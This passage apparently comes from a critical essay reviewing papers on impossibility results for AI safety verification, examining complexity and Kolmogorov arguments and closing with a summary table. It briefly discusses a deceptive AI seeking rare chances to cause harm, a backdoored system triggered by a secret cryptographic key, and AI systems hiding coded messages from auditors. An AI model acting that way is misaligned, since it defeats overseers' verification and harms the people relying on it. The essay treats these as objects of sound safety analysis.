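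This also undermines the claim that the third result is independent of the first. If P equalled NP, an algorithm could read a feedforward network's weights and quickly verify any of the usual linear properties, for infinitely many inputs at once. The third result can therefore hold for verifiers that read the weights only if P and NP differ.

Agarwal's experiment does not close the gap. It used a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound method that computes bounds layer by layer proved this for 49 per cent of the region, but not for 64 per cent or more. According to Agarwal, the theorem guarantees this shortfall. But 32 such units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so an exact check would be easy. The network was also right on only 95 per cent of a grid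 of test points, so it may not have the property everywhere in the region, in which case a sound method should not certify it.

The third result is more convincing as a limit on testing. Outside auditors often see only a model's outputs, and even developers who have a large model's weights cannot determine from them everything it will do. If a tester knows only a model's answers, and any behaviour on untested prompts is possible, then the tester can rule out a failure only by testing every prompt. A long context window allows far too many prompts for that. The tester can avoid this limit only by learning something about how the model works internally. The limit applies to a single finite model and does not depend on any unproved conjecture about complexity.

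Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim specify which of the three properties it gives up and which inputs it covers. For example, OpenAI claimed in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, but that figure came from a particular set of prompts and gives no bound for other prompts.

### An error rate close to zero

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that safety becomes harder to verify as it becomes more important. The more capable a system is, the more damage it could do, so society will demand an error rate ever closer to zero. Yao then argues that verifying such a low rate is intractable, and that safe systems are so rare that training will almost never find one.

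Yao claims that verifying a system's safety on every input is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check quickly. Here the certificate is an input on which the system is unsafe. To prove the claim, Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a system with m input bits that behaves unsafely exactly on the inputs that make the formula false. The system is safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

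Yao adds that the problem stays hard when the verifier may tolerate some errors. But the proof covers only error rates below 2^−m. Since there are 2^m inputs, a single unsafe input gives a rate of 2^−m, so the verifier still can't tolerate any errors.

Yao gives one error in a billion as an example of the standard required in aviation and medicine, and claims that this falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers that tolerance only for small systems, those with up to 29 input bits. These have at most 537 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. For larger systems, random testing can give an approximate answer. If three billion random inputs cause no failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate on such inputs is below one in a billion.

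Yao anticipates the objection that average performance may be good enough. A capable AI with bad goals would look for the rare situations in which it can cause harm, so a low average rate of harm is not reassuring. This and the threat of attackers are good reasons to demand safety on every input. However, the "worst case" in the theorem is the system that is hardest to verify, not the input on which a given system behaves worst. The traffic lights, for example, are safe in every situation and also easy to verify.

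The two kinds of worst case could coincide if an AI system deliberately made itself hard to verify. Yao describes a system whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so nobody can efficiently find the trigger. Such systems can exist if the cryptography is secure. A developer who relies on testing might deploy one, though not if they insisted on a proof.

### How rare are safe systems?

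Yao argues that safe systems are rare by counting functions. There are 2^(2^m) possible functions with m input bits and a yes-or-no output. If only one of them is safe, the fraction that is safe is 1 in 65,536 for four bits and about 1 in 10³⁰⁸ for ten.

The argument depends entirely on the assumption that only one function is safe. With four bits there are 16 inputs. If only one of them is dangerous and either answer is acceptable for the other 15, half of all the functions are safe. If three inputs are dangerous, one function in eight is safe. The share of safe functions depends on how many answers the safety rule fixes, which we can't learn from counting the functions.

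Even when only one function is safe, it may be easy to find. In Yao's example, the only safe function outputs 0 for every input, and a network with all its weights set to zero computes it. Useful functions are just as rare. Only one of the 2^1,024 functions with ten input bits correctly reports whether two five-bit numbers are equal, yet a programmer can write it in one line and a small network can learn it. Training adjusts weights in response to examples rather than picking functions at random, and the architecture makes some functions far easier to reach than others.

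Yao also claims that the safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of all settings, as a line takes up no area in a plane. The proof starts from a setting that is safe by some margin and changes the weights slightly to reduce the margin. Yao then concludes that every safe setting has unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it.

This step is wrong. If a bridge must carry 10 tonnes and can carry 12, removing a gram of steel weakens it but leaves it safe. Similarly, suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w times its input, inputs are between 0 and 1, and any output above 1 is unsafe. Then every w from 0 to 1 is safe, which is half of the range from 0 to 2. Even if unsafe settings were arbitrarily close to every safe one, the safe ones could still take up nearly all the volume. For example, there are fractions arbitrarily close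 to every irrational number, but the set of fractions has measure zero.

Yao's own data also contradict the claim. In a sample of 50,000 random linear systems, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard rate of at most 1 per cent. If the safe set had measure zero, the expected number would be zero. At the observed rate, random sampling would find a safe system after about 270 draws on average. On a real chip, the weights can take only finitely many settings, so the set of unsafe settings also has measure zero, as every finite set does.

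At most, the counting argument shows that safety will not usually arise by chance, so training has to supply information about what is safe. But the same is true of arithmetic and translation, which networks do learn. To find out how often training produces safe networks, researchers have to study trained networks rather than count all possible functions.

### Outputs too complex to certify

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses a theorem about individual finite objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it with a loop. There are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings, so at least 99.9 per cent of those strings have a complexity of 999,990 bits or more.

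In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that a fixed set of axioms can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above some limit, although nearly all long strings are complex. Suppose we write a program that goes through all proofs from the axioms until it finds a proof that some string has a complexity above one million bits, then prints that string. The program might be 10,000 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. So if the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists.

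This does not conflict with the fact that every true safety claim about a finite machine has a proof. A claim that a string has high complexity means that no shorter program will ever print it, and although the string is finite, some of those programs may run forever. If we count only programs that print the string within a fixed number of steps, we can settle the question by running every shorter program for that long.

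Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string containing the input, the output and the policy that the output must obey. The theorem is that, for large enough n, a verifier with fixed axioms cannot prove the combined statement "this interaction complies with the policy, and its complexity is above n".

The unprovable part of this statement is about complexity. Suppose a policy requires a self-driving car to choose a speed of at most 30 kilometres per hour, and the car chooses 25 after receiving a large, noisy camera image. The encoded interaction is very complex because the noise is incompressible, and this complexity may be impossible to prove. But proving that the car complied only requires comparing 25 with 30.

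Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and it is false whenever a program can check compliance with the policy, because a record of the check is a proof of compliance. Some policies lead to unprovable cases, such as a rule that the output must be a program that never performs a forbidden operation. Those cases come from the theorems of Turing and Gödel, and can arise with very short programs, such as one that searches for a contradiction in ZFC.

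As a remedy, Hasan proposes that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible advice, but it does not fit Hasan's conclusion. Checking the proofs also requires fixed rules, and if no fixed set of rules could certify every compliant output, some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach.

A safety case would need a statement like Chaitin's only if it had to show that something contains no hidden pattern. For example, an auditor might want to know that a long, random-looking list of numbers from one AI system contains no coded message to another. If any kind of code were possible, no proof based on the numbers alone could rule out such a message. The auditor would do better to control where the numbers come from, for instance by requiring a physical source of noise.

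### What is left for a single model

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites both Agarwal and Yao as showing limits on verifying alignment. Großmann also grants that these are worst-case results, which do not make every restricted system or every property hard to verify. For one deployed model with constant weights, fixed precision, a bounded window and limited outside memory, the results sort as follows:

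| Result | What the proof gives | What follows for this one model |
|---|---|---|
| Regress of larger computers | A cost for checkers that must be right about all machines of a given size | Neither undecidability nor a definite cost |
| Trakhtenbrot's theorem | Undecidability over all sentences and finite structures of every size | Neither |
| Unlimited self-modification | Undecidability over all programs | Neither, if updates are bounded or each has a proof |
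| NP-hardness and coNP-completeness | A probable cost that grows with the size of the system | No definite cost |
| Rice's theorem in the trilemma | Undecidability for Turing-complete transformers | Neither |
| Finite evidence in the trilemma | A limit on tests that see only outputs | A definite cost: without other knowledge, one has to test every prompt |
| Counting functions, measure zero | A count that assumes one safe function, and a faulty proof | Neither |
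| Chaitin's theorem | Unprovable statements about the complexity of single strings | Neither, unless safety depends on such a statement |
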